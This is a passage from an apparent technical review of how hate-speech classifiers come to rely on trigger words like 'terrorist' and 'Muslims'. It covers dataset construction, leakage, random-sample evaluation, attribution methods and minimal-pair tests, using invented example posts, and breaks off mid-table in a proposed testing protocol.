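Labelling guides can also tie a word to the hateful label. Waseem and Hovy's guide counts a tweet as offensive if it uses a racial slur or supports a hashtag such as "#BanIslam". Kulkarni and colleagues' guide goes further and treats some hashtags as "hurtful by themselves", including #CoronaJihad, which blamed Muslims for spreading Covid-19. If annotators followed that guide literally, a tweet that quotes #CoronaJihad to condemn it would get the same label as one that endorses it.

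A model that flags every post with such a hashtag has learned the guide's rule, so relying on the hashtag will not lower its test score. However, when Yin and Zubiaga compared the guides of four popular Twitter datasets, they noted that one told annotators to consider context because even a very offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hateful.

Annotators may react to offensive words even when the guide tells them not to. In a pilot round, Rahman and colleagues found that their workers labelled many pornographic tweets as hateful. They rewrote the guide, but some workers still did this. In the final round, they discarded 274 tweets because of inconsistent answers. In about half of these, a worker had called the tweet hateful without marking hateful language, a target, or both. Razo and Kübler cite an experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which annotators labelled fewer posts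 in African-American English as abusive after the researchers drew attention to the writers' dialect and race.

These findings concern crude language and dialect, and nobody in this literature seems to have tested whether annotators react to "terrorist" in the same way. Kulkarni and colleagues did find that posts with abusive words were more likely to be labeled "offensive", but their guide defined that label partly by derogatory words, so the annotators may have been following the guide.

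Labeling hostile posts harmless may do more damage than the opposite mistake. Wiegand and colleagues wondered whether overt abuse is so common in the boosted random datasets because annotators notice it more easily. If so, some implicitly hostile posts reach the annotators, who label them harmless. A model trained on those labels would lack examples of implicit hostility marked as abuse and would also learn to classify such posts as harmless.

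### Discarding harmless posts

As the last step before training, teams often discard harmless posts until the classes are similar in size, as Aldreabi and Blackburn did with about half of theirs. Suppose a team has 500 hateful posts and 5,000 harmless ones, and "terrorist" occurs in 200 of each, so half of the posts with the word are hateful. If the team keeps a random 500 of the harmless posts, about 20 of those will contain "terrorist". The hateful posts will then make up 200 of the 220 posts with the word, or about 91%.

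The share of harmless posts containing "terrorist" is 4% both before and after. But 180 harmless posts that use the word are gone, and a model could have learned the word's other uses from them.

### What a model learns from the counts

A logistic regression with a single feature shows what happens next. It calculates

probability of hate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w × x))

where x is 1 if the post contains "terrorist" and 0 if it doesn't, w is the weight of the word, and b is the score of a post without it. Training sets b and w so that the predicted probabilities match the shares in the data.

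Of the 780 posts without the word, 300 are hateful and 480 harmless. That gives odds of 0.625, and b = ln 0.625, or about −0.47. Of the posts with the word, 200 are hateful and 20 harmless, so b + w = ln 10, or about 2.30. The weight is the difference:

w = ln 10 − ln 0.625 = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The model therefore gives a 91% probability of hate to every post containing "terrorist", including the one about the trial of an uncle's killer. Discarding harmless posts raised b from −2.77 to −0.47 but didn't change the word's weight, which would also have been ln 16 with all 5,000 harmless posts. With the full data, the model would have given posts containing the word a probability of only 50%.

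Suppose someone runs the model on a stream of posts about a recent attack. Hateful posts make up 5% of the stream, and "terrorist" occurs in 16% of them and in 15% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 posts, 80 hateful and 1,425 harmless ones contain the word. Only about 5% of the posts with the word are hateful, about the same as in the whole stream, yet the model still gives each of them a 91% probability of being hateful.

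Two changes produce this error. Hate is rarer in the stream than in the training data, and that alone would have lowered the figure from 91% to 34% if the word had kept its old frequencies of 40% and 4%. The figure falls further because harmless writers use the word almost as often as hateful ones. A team that knew how rare hate was in the stream could correct for the first change by lowering b, but the second makes the word's weight wrong. A prevalence of 5% is also high compared with Tonneau and colleagues' random samples, where it stayed below 2% in every language and country.

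### Why a network that reads context still takes the shortcut

BERT takes context into account, so it doesn't have to give "terrorist" the same weight in every sentence. Whether it learns to use the context depends on how much doing so improves its predictions during training.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For each post, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. On the 1,000 invented posts, a model that always answered 50% would have a total loss of 693. The one-word model reduces this to 587, of which 520 comes from posts without "terrorist" and only 67 from posts with it. Learning to interpret the word perfectly in context could therefore remove at most 67, or 11% of the remaining loss, which is less than the 106 already removed by detecting the word.

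Only 20 harmless posts contain the word, so a network with 110 million weights can memorise them, perhaps by a name or an odd phrase in each, instead of learning a general rule. The training loss falls just as far as it would if the network had learned to tell accusations from news reports. The difference appears only on new posts that came from a different search.

This reasoning makes the shortcut likely but not certain. BERT learned much about context before it was trained to detect hate speech, so it may learn some contexts almost as easily as single words. A network can also use both, relying on the word when the rest of the post gives little help.

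The evidence from trained models is patchy. Wiegand and colleagues ran the football test with FastText, a classifier that largely ignores word order and so could use little context. *DefVerify* (2024) compares what models fail to recognize with the labels in their training data. One model did not recognize hate speech against men, and in its data 408 posts mentioning "men" were labeled harmless and only 120 hateful. But another model failed on "man" although nearly half of the matching posts were labeled hateful, so such counts explain only some of the failures.

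Rahman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about BERT. They trained it on 3,779 tweets from their dataset and split the test results by whether a tweet contained a word from the lists of slurs and swear words. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Test tweets | Hateful tweets that BERT caught | Harmless tweets that BERT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 65 of 119 (55%) | 88 of 518 (17%) |
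| Without a listed word | 4 of 15 (27%) | 11 of 294 (4%) |

BERT's F1 on the hateful class was 0.48 for tweets with listed words and 0.27 for tweets without them. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because hateful tweets were much rarer in the second group, which lowers precision. Recall is a fairer measure, but it is based on just 15 tweets and has a margin of error of about 22 points.

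The harmless tweets give a firmer result because there are more of them. BERT flagged them over four times as often when they contained a listed word, even though Rahman and colleagues had collected its training tweets without a keyword filter. This is consistent with reliance on words, but harmless tweets that contain slurs may also resemble hateful ones in other ways, such as their anger or subject. Separating the two explanations would require changing only the listed words in each tweet and running BERT again.

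## Why the test score comes out too high

A detector that relies on trigger words can do well on its final test because the test posts usually come from the same collection as the training posts. A random split keeps the word patterns roughly the same in both sets. In the invented dataset above, ten in eleven posts containing "terrorist" were hateful, and the share would be about the same in a random tenth of the dataset. A model that flags every post with the word would be right about those posts roughly ten times out of eleven in both training and testing.

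Hateful posts that the search missed are absent from both parts, and the score can't reflect them. A detector's recall is an average over the kinds of hateful post that the test happens to contain:

recall = share overt × recall on overt posts + share implicit × recall on implicit posts

If nine in ten of the hateful test posts are overt, a detector could miss every implicit post and lose only 10 points of recall.

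### A worked example

A hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts contains 450 overtly hostile posts, 50 implicitly hostile ones and 500 harmless ones. Of the harmless posts, 100 contain a trigger word. The detector catches 96% of the overt posts but 30% of the implicit ones. It flags 40% of the harmless posts that contain a trigger word and 2% of those that don't.

It therefore catches 447 of the 500 hateful posts (432 overt and 15 implicit) and wrongly flags 48 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.90. A word-list baseline that flags every post with a trigger word would catch the 450 overt posts and wrongly flag 100 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.86.

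The table below shows what happens when the mix of posts changes but the detector's four rates stay the same.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: half hateful, 10% of hate implicit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 60% of hate implicit | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 5% of posts hateful | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Both changes | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

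The original test also understates the detector's advantage over the word list, which is 4 points on that test and 16 to 18 points on the others. So when a word list scores nearly as well as a detector, it may only be because the test was easy.

These rates are invented, but they show that a score like the Reddit detector's 0.92 is compatible with missing most implicit hostility.

### Prevalence is a separate problem

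The two changes lower the score in different ways. Making more of the hate implicit lowers recall, because the detector misses most implicit posts. Making hate rarer leaves recall at 0.89 and lowers precision:

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

With 50 hateful posts and 950 harmless ones, the detector makes about 45 correct flags and 91 false alarms.

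Low prevalence would lower the F1 of a detector that did not rely on trigger words just as much. Suppose such a detector caught 90% of both overt and implicit hateful posts and flagged 10% of harmless posts. Its F1 would be 0.90 on the original test and would stay the same if most of the hate were implicit, but it would fall to 0.47 if only 5% of posts were hateful. A low F1 in realistic traffic is therefore poor evidence that a detector relies on keywords, and much lower recall on implicit posts than on overt ones is better evidence.

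In the example, harmless posts with a trigger word cause 76 of the 91 false alarms, though they make up only a fifth of the harmless posts. That share is probably too high for ordinary traffic. If only 2% of harmless posts contained a trigger word, F1 at 5% prevalence would be 0.74 instead of 0.48.

Large language models can show the same combination of high recall and low precision. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), 10–40% of the sentences were harmful. The models often caught over 85% of the harmful ones, but they also often flagged 60–70% of all sentences, and their precision was often below 30%.

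### Leakage between training and test posts

Scores also come out too high when information about the test posts reaches the model during training, which researchers call leakage. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found leakage in two of the best-scoring detectors of the time, both of which used Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

The first detector, by Badjatiya and colleagues, worked in two steps. A neural network learned a vector for each word from the labelled tweets, and a second model then classified each tweet by the average of its word vectors. The team excluded the test tweets from training in the second step but not in the first, so the word vectors already reflected the test labels. When Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training tweets alone, macro-F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731.

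Agrawal and Awekar, who built the second detector, balanced the classes by making three copies of every hateful tweet before they split the data. Many test tweets therefore had an exact copy in the training set. Splitting first and copying afterwards lowered macro-F1 from 0.945 to 0.796.

Arango and colleagues calculated that a trivial rule, which calls a test tweet hateful if the training set contains a copy of it, would have scored 0.66 on such data. That estimate is much too low, and the rule would have scored about 0.99. They used the chance that a tweet's three copies end up on both sides of the split, which is 38% when the test set is 15% of the data. But the rule's recall depends on the chance that a hateful tweet already in the test set has at least one copy in training, which is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%.

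Accidental duplicates, such as retweets and copied slogans, can also raise the test score. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) describes a way to measure this effect. Researchers delete every training post that is identical or nearly identical to a test post, leave the test set unchanged, and retrain the model.

### The same authors on both sides

A random split can also put one person's posts in both the training and test data, and a model can then score well by recognizing that person's style or favourite subjects. In the version of Waseem and Hovy's data that Arango and colleagues could still download in late 2018, two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote nearly all the racist tweets, and the other wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A rule that recognized these two users and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless would have an F1 of 0.87, weighted by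 class size.

To remove this advantage, they split the data so that no author appeared in both parts. Macro-F1 fell to 0.44 for the first detector and 0.35 for the second. The first caught 15% of the hateful tweets and the second 3.5%.

This is strong evidence that the original scores were too high, but weak evidence about how well the detectors recognize hostility to Muslims. Each training set had to include at least 85% of every class, so the main author of the racist tweets must always have been in training. That left at most about 70 racist tweets, all by other people, for any of the tests. The detectors failed mainly on sexist tweets by people whose tweets were not in the training set. The dataset contains hardly any hostility to Muslims from anyone besides the main author, so it is unknown how well the detectors would recognize it in another person's tweets.

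Arango and colleagues then built a more varied training set. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added hateful tweets from another collection. On a separate set of tweets about immigrants and women, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one detector and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other, although the new training set was half the size. Flagging every tweet in that test set would have given an F1 of 0.59, because 42% of them were hateful. The retrained detectors flagged far more tweets than before, including well over half of the harmless ones. Macro-F1 rose by only 4 and 7 points, although Arango and colleagues present the gain in hateful-class F1 as a substantial improvement.

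### Harder splits and other datasets

Splitting the data differently can show how much a score depends on the similarity between training and test posts. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) did this in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, using 22,317 Reddit comments that another team had found by searching for hate keywords. They fine-tuned a model, took its final vector for each comment, and grouped comments with similar vectors. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, keeping the share of hateful comments equal in both.

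With random splits, BERT and three related models had an F1 of about 0.82 on the hateful class. When the test set was the region of comments farthest from the rest, F1 was mostly between 0 and 0.25. The drop was not simply due to worse training sets, because in a parallel experiment on a second dataset, models trained on such splits did as well on a separate random test as models trained on random splits.

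Züfle and colleagues chose these splits to be difficult, so the results are close to a worst case. They also looked for a visible property of the text that would explain the difficulty and found no clear one. Their experiment shows that the models fail on unfamiliar kinds of comment, but not that unfamiliar words are the reason.

Testing on another team's dataset is a more common check. Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT detectors lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1 when Swamy and colleagues trained them on one of four datasets and tested them on another. For two of the datasets, detectors trained on one did well on the other, which Swamy's team attributed to the similar search terms used to collect them. A second dataset is therefore an independent test only if its builders used different search terms.

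### Small tests and easy posts

Chance can make a score on a small test set too high or too low, but researchers who try several designs and publish the one that scores best tend to publish a score that is too high. Suppose ten designs would each classify 88% of posts correctly in the long run. On 200 test posts, the highest of the ten scores would average almost 92% if the designs' errors were independent. In practice the increase is smaller because similar designs make many of the same mistakes.

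The problem is worse when hateful posts are rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, three of which were hateful. The model classified 97.7% of the posts correctly, the same accuracy as a rule that flags nothing. GPT-4o caught one hateful post and missed two, and its one false alarm was satire mocking Islamophobic reasoning. Its F1 score was 0.40, and catching one more hateful post would have raised it to 0.67.

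Some teams also remove the posts that are hard to classify. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) started with about 25,000 tweets, kept only those on which all annotators agreed, and balanced the classes, which left 4,324. That may suit an experiment on trust, but a detector's score on such a set would be too high. Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators had disagreed on a larger share of the hateful tweets that detectors missed than of hateful tweets overall.

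High agreement between annotators can therefore reflect easy material as well as careful work. The Reddit annotators had a kappa of 0.955, while *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.50 for a later set of 540,000 tweets. The comparison is rough, because the later annotators chose among three labels and kappa tends to be lower when one label is very common. But some of the gap probably comes from differences between the posts.

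### Tests on random samples

The most direct remedy is to test detectors on randomly sampled posts. Tonneau and colleagues did this with *HateDay*, the random sample of tweets from one day in 2022, to evaluate public detectors in eight languages and four countries. They measured average precision, which is the precision averaged over the whole range of recall when posts are ranked from most to least hateful by the detector. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the proportion of posts that are hateful.

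Across models and samples, average precision was 0.87 on HateCheck, a set of short posts written to test particular abilities, but 0.40 on existing academic datasets and 0.09 on the random tweets. Google's Perspective was usually the best of the detectors.

| Sample | Hateful tweets in random sample | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
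| German | 1.0% | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.59 | – | 0.12 |
| India | 1.7% | 0.62 | – | 0.43 |

No detector had precision and recall both above 0.5 in any sample. The highest F1 was 0.47, for India.

Much of this drop occurs because hateful tweets are rare. An average precision of 0.10 on English tweets is about 25 times what a random ranking would score. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues provides figures for estimating the effect of rarity. Under a narrower definition of hate speech, taken from Twitter's own policy, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average, and about half of these were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best detectors ranked highest.

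Out of 100,000 tweets, 290 would be hateful. Flagging the top 3.2% would mean flagging 3,200 tweets, of which about 145 would be hateful, so precision would be 4.5%. The detector would catch about half of all the hateful tweets, and its false-alarm rate would be only about 3%. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 94%. These figures are rough because they are based on averages over eight languages, but they show how a detector can do well in the laboratory and still be hopeless as a filter.

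Prevalence explains low recall less easily than it explains low precision. Catching half of the hateful tweets is a poor result on any test, though a team could catch more by accepting more false alarms. The same trade-off applies to newer models. GPT-5.1, which Tonneau and colleagues gave a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples, reached high recall only at very low precision.

Anti-Muslim hate may be easier to detect than these averages suggest. In 10 of the 12 *HateDay* samples, religious hate made up a smaller share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets. Political hate was the most common blind spot, and academic datasets contain little of it. Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better on samples whose targets of hate more closely resembled those in existing datasets (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). This would help explain the good result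 for India, where much of the hate is against Muslims.

The random samples also give some evidence about reliance on words. In the 2026 study, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were merely offensive, with insults or swearing but no attack on a protected group. In a side check on Twitter's moderation, Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million posts from that day for nine phrases meant to catch only unambiguous calls for violence, including "exterminate muslims". Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence, a precision of about 6%.

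In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), local experts labelled a sample of new Facebook posts and compared their labels with the model's decisions. The model wrongly flagged harmless posts that contained terms typical of hate speech and missed hateful posts that lacked them. This is the pattern critics describe, but the experts were looking for types of error and did not measure how common each was.

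Random samples may be harder to classify than what people actually post, because platforms may already have deleted the most obvious hate. *Stronger Together* (2025), whose detector did badly on social media posts from New Zealand, warns that most platforms moderate content before researchers see it. This can't have mattered much on Twitter in 2022, because the tweets were collected about ten minutes after posting and 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later.

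A detector with low precision can still be useful if people check what it flags, but checking takes a lot of work. In *NaijaHate* (2024), Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues estimate that moderators would have to read about 10,000 flagged Nigerian tweets a day to deal with 60% of the hateful ones. For most *HateDay* samples, reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of all tweets would catch only 20–40% of the hate.

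Neither Reddit paper reports a test on a random sample. The Indian part of *HateDay* would allow a first attempt at one, since about 140 of its 20,000 tweets should be hateful towards a religious group, mostly Muslims. That is enough to estimate recall to within about 8 percentage points. There would be fewer under the stricter 2026 labels, under which only 167 of 30,000 Indian tweets are hateful in any way. A detector trained on Reddit might also do badly on Indian tweets just because people write differently there, so a fair test of the original detector would need a random sample of Reddit comments as well.

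## How to test whether a detector depends on particular words

The easiest tests measure only how well words predict the labels in a dataset. A stronger test is to edit the posts and check whether the detector's decisions change.

### The word-list baseline

This test compares the detector's F1 with a word list's F1 on the same posts. The list has to be final before anyone sees the test posts, because it is easy to find words that happen to fit 200 posts.

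A bag-of-words model is a tougher baseline than a keyword list. It learns a weight for every word in the training posts and ignores their order. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses such a model on film reviews to see what a more complex classifier adds to word-spotting. If the bag-of-words model beats the keyword list, the gain comes from words not on the list. A neural detector that beats the bag-of-words model is using more than the presence of words.

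Comparing the keyword list's and the detector's decisions post by post is more informative than comparing their F1 scores. Suppose each classifies 172 of 200 posts correctly. If they get the same 28 posts wrong, the detector may be doing little more than matching the listed words. If they get 28 different posts wrong, the detector must be using other information. But even identical decisions would only show that the detector could have relied on the listed words.

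### Separate scores for posts with and without trigger words

The next test is to split posts by whether they contain a listed word, as Rahman and colleagues did for BERT, and calculate recall and the false-alarm rate for each group. Two other models they tested also did worse on posts without listed words. An LSTM caught 37 of the 119 hateful tweets with a listed word but 2 of the 15 without one. An LSTM that reads in both directions caught 40 of the 119 and 1 of the 15.

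Reliance on trigger words would produce a gap like this, but posts without those words may also be harder for everyone to classify, including people. Agreement between annotators helps to separate the two explanations. If annotators agree about implicit posts as often as about overt ones, and the detector still misses far more of the implicit ones, difficulty is a weak explanation for the gap.

### How attribution methods work

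Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a single prediction. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Suppose an invented detector gives the harmless post "Muslims condemn terrorists" a 90% probability of being hateful. LIME then takes four steps:

1. Make copies of the post with some of the words deleted. Three words allow eight versions, including the full post and an empty one. Longer posts allow far too many, so LIME draws a random sample.
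2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Give more influence to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the detector's score by adding up one weight for each word present.

The eight invented scores are:

| Other words kept | With "terrorists" | Without "terrorists" |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims, condemn | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Muslims | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| condemn | 0.66 | 0.04 |
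| none | 0.68 | 0.06 |

If all copies count equally, a word's weight is the average score of the copies that contain it minus the average of those that don't. For "terrorists" that is 0.79 − 0.14 = 0.65. "Muslims" gets 0.21 and "condemn" gets −0.02, which gives the formula

score ≈ 0.045 + 0.65 × terrorists + 0.21 × Muslims − 0.02 × condemn

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the full post the formula gives 0.885, close to the detector's 0.90. It would fit much worse if "terrorists" raised the score only in the company of "Muslims", because a sum of separate weights can't express that.

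SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words to an empty post one at a time and averages each word's effect on the score over all possible orders. In this example, the weights match LIME's and sum to 0.84, the difference between the scores of the full post and the empty one.

Integrated Gradients needs access to the inside of the network. It starts from a blank input, usually vectors of zeros, and moves in small steps towards the vectors of the real post. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each number in those vectors:

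contribution = (real value − blank value) × average sensitivity along the path

Adding up the contributions of a word's numbers gives the weight of the word.

### Why a high weight does not prove a fault

In the example, the weights help to explain a mistake, since "condemn" hardly lowers the score. But "terrorists" should have a high weight in "All Muslims are terrorists", because removing it leaves "All Muslims are", which makes no accusation. Even a perfect detector's score would fall sharply.

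Two more invented detectors show why the weight alone settles nothing.

| Post | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All Muslims are terrorists | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All Muslims are | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Muslims condemn terrorists | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The two detectors give the same results on the first two rows. Only the third row, which keeps the word but changes the meaning, shows that A depends on the word and B on the accusation.

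Researchers often read more into the weights than this. *CALM* (2026), a paper on making language models more culturally aware, lists "terrorist" among the words with high weights under both SHAP and LIME, and treats the methods' agreement as support for the model's "cultural reasoning process". But agreement that a word matters doesn't show that it matters for a good reason.

*An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) interprets LIME's top words as evidence that offensive language drives the detector's decisions. For one post, the top words are a sexist insult and "yall", and the paper describes both as strongly offensive. But "yall" is just a plural "you", common in the American South and in African-American English, so its weight may reflect bias against a dialect.

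### Where the methods disagree

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a detector of toxic comments. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on 20,000 reader comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 more. It classified 94% of these correctly, though labelling every comment non-toxic would have been correct 92% of the time. Its F1 score for the toxic class was 0.62. It caught 196 toxic comments, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 non-toxic ones.

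Dhara and Sheth then examined selected examples of correct and incorrect predictions. SHAP tended to concentrate the weight on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread it over many. In false alarms, SHAP sometimes put most of the weight on a single swear word or political term that was not abusive in context. They describe this as a recurring pattern and call it "lexical over-attribution."

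Their evidence for the pattern is thin. They did not count how many of the 118 false alarms showed it, and they published no measure of how far the two methods agreed. Their published examples use different comments, two for SHAP and another for Integrated Gradients, so readers can't compare the methods on the same text. They also did not remove the highlighted words to see whether the predictions changed. The study gives good reason to suspect that the detector relies on single words, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

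Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, measured how closely four explanation methods agreed when ranking the words in a post. One of their two datasets contained about 20,000 English posts, 15% of which explicitly targeted Muslims. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The two methods that agreed most had a tau of about 0.45. LIME's rankings were almost unrelated to the others or slightly opposed to them, perhaps partly because LIME scores whole words while the other methods score fragments.

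Researchers also disagree about which method to trust. The usual check is to remove the words that a method ranks highest and measure how far the detector's confidence falls. In Qureshi and colleagues' English data, it fell by 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and by 0.25 for LIME. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) reports the opposite ranking. The two results are hard to compare because Qureshi and colleagues used each method to help train a separate detector, so their figures reflect the detectors as well as the methods.

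Attribution methods can also be biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that Integrated Gradients tended to give full stops more weight than commas. A researcher who sees a high weight on "terrorist" should therefore treat it as tentative evidence that the detector relies on the word, and test this by changing the post.

### Deleting and masking words

Researchers can delete trigger words from flagged posts or mask them, replacing each with BERT's blank marker. Either way, they need to compare the results with those from removing random words, because removing any word can change a decision. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), masking a random token changed 1.8% of a tweet classifier's decisions. Masking suspect tokens, which included "white", "you" and "is", changed far more.

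If deleting a word changes the detector's decision, the decision depended on that word in that post. That dependence may be justified, as with "All Muslims are terrorists". An unchanged decision is also ambiguous, because a word-driven detector may still classify the post as hateful if it contains a second trigger word. Deleting all the listed words together solves that problem but makes the post less natural.

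Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that when a word is deleted, a detector may change its decision simply because it has never seen broken text like "All Muslims are". Masking the word is little better, since BERT saw mask tokens in its original training but not while it was learning to detect hate. Having BERT fill the gap also fails, because about half the time it guesses the original word, which leaves the sentence unchanged.

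Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps with a language model they trained on harmless posts. This let them calculate two scores for a word. Necessity is roughly how often the detector changes its decision when the word changes. Sufficiency is how often it still flags the post when the word stays and other words change. This second comparison separated detectors A and B.

One of their detectors had, in effect, learned to flag any mention of Muslims. In the test post "These women disgust me so much", the necessity of "disgust" was 0.96 and the sufficiency of "women" was 0.3. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.2 and the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 1.

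The researchers trained six BERT detectors, using two kinds of label on each of three datasets, and calculated scores for the word "Muslims" in openly hateful posts. The last column below comes from a separate set of neutral and positive statements about Muslims.

| Training data and labels | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
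| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

SHAP's weights for the detectors in the second and fourth rows are nearly equal, but one flagged 78% of the harmless mentions and the other 22%. LIME's weight for the third detector is almost zero, so anyone relying on LIME alone would have concluded that the word "Muslims" hardly mattered, but that detector also flagged 78%.

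Sufficiency has a correlation of 0.97 with the share of harmless mentions flagged (the last column), compared with 0.62 for SHAP. LIME's values are tiny, but its correlation is 0.83 because it ranks the detectors in roughly the right order. These correlations come from only six detectors, and the one in the fourth row accounts for most of the pattern.

### Finding shortcuts and checking them by rewriting

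All of these tests require someone to suspect a word first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search by giving GPT-4o batches of unlabelled training texts and asking it for surface patterns that might correlate with a label. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for a text, such as "contains one of these religious words".

This produced 1,695 candidate patterns on the Civil Comments collection of reader comments. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate patterns, then kept those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They ranked the remaining patterns and took the top ten.

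The next stage tested whether a trained model used the patterns. GPT-4o rewrote texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as exploited if removing it lowered the trained model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

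BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns in the reader comments. Removing religious words, including "muslim" and "christian", lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points for both models. This figure is an upper bound on the effect of those words, because the rewriting usually removed several patterns from a comment at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, BERT still relied on nine of the ten, including religious words.

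The rewriting may also have made some comments milder. A reviewer found that 49 of 50 rewritten comments had kept their label, but the check covered only five comments for each pattern. For anti-Muslim hate speech, removing "Muslim" could remove the offence, so a fair version of this test would remove words like "terrorist" and keep the mention of Muslims.

The method gave a different result on film reviews. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" predicted the labels with an average precision above 0.80. But when GPT-4o removed them while keeping the reviewer's opinion, BERT's predictions changed by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as exploited. A word list can therefore predict a dataset's labels well even when a detector does not need the listed words. However, the longer reviews contain many other opinion words, so BERT may have used those instead.

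Ravuru and Srivastava also tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that BERT exploited nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa six. They did not find that either model exploited the pattern most strongly associated with a label, and they present this as proof that a strong association need not lead to exploitation. Their evidence is too weak to prove this. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by about 7 points, but they had only 27 usable rewrites and estimated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

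The automated search with GPT-4o still worked better than counting words. Ranking single words by their association with toxicity put only insults in the top ten. The patterns GPT-4o found covered six of the eight identity groups labeled in the dataset, including Muslims. A researcher who tested only the most hateful-sounding words would have missed these patterns.

### Minimal pairs

Minimal pairs are the most direct test of whether a detector responds to meaning. Someone writes two posts that differ in a word or phrase, and annotators label both without seeing the detector's decisions. A good set of pairs varies the meaning and the trigger word separately.

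| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger word | All Muslims are terrorists | Muslims condemn terrorists |
| Without one | Muslims aren't welcome on our street | Muslims are welcome on our street |

A detector that depends on "terrorists" would get the top right and bottom left posts wrong. A pair should count as correct only if the detector classifies both posts correctly. A detector that flagged everything would then score zero instead of 50%.

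Ordinary users sometimes write one half of such a pair by accident. Tonneau and colleagues found several harmless tweets with high hate scores that would have been hateful with a few letters changed, including one that called emigration a catastrophe.

Minimal pairs are limited because researchers invent them. HateCheck's posts come largely from templates, and a detector can fail on them because they are unlike the posts it was trained on. Editing real posts helps with this problem. A detector can also pass every test and still miss kinds of hostility that nobody thought to include. Minimal pairs can show that a detector makes a particular mistake, but not how often it will do so in use.

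### Testing on posts collected without keywords

To find out how much the mistakes matter, a researcher has to run the detector on posts collected without a keyword search. This can reveal failures that tests built from a word list would miss, but it doesn't show whether particular words caused them.

Recall is hard to measure on a random sample because few posts are hateful. The Kenyan part of *HateDay* has only 31 hateful tweets in 20,000, so a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Precision takes much less labelling to measure. Annotators can estimate it to within 7 points by labelling 200 posts chosen at random from those the detector flags.

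### A protocol for a 2,000-post dataset

A dataset the size of the Reddit collection can support most of these tests if its builders plan for them. They should first choose a list of trigger words and then collect examples for the four groups in the table below. The rates in the fourth column are invented, and the last column shows how precisely the dataset would measure them.

| Group | Posts | Measure | If the rate were | 95% margin (points) |
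|---|---|---|---|---|
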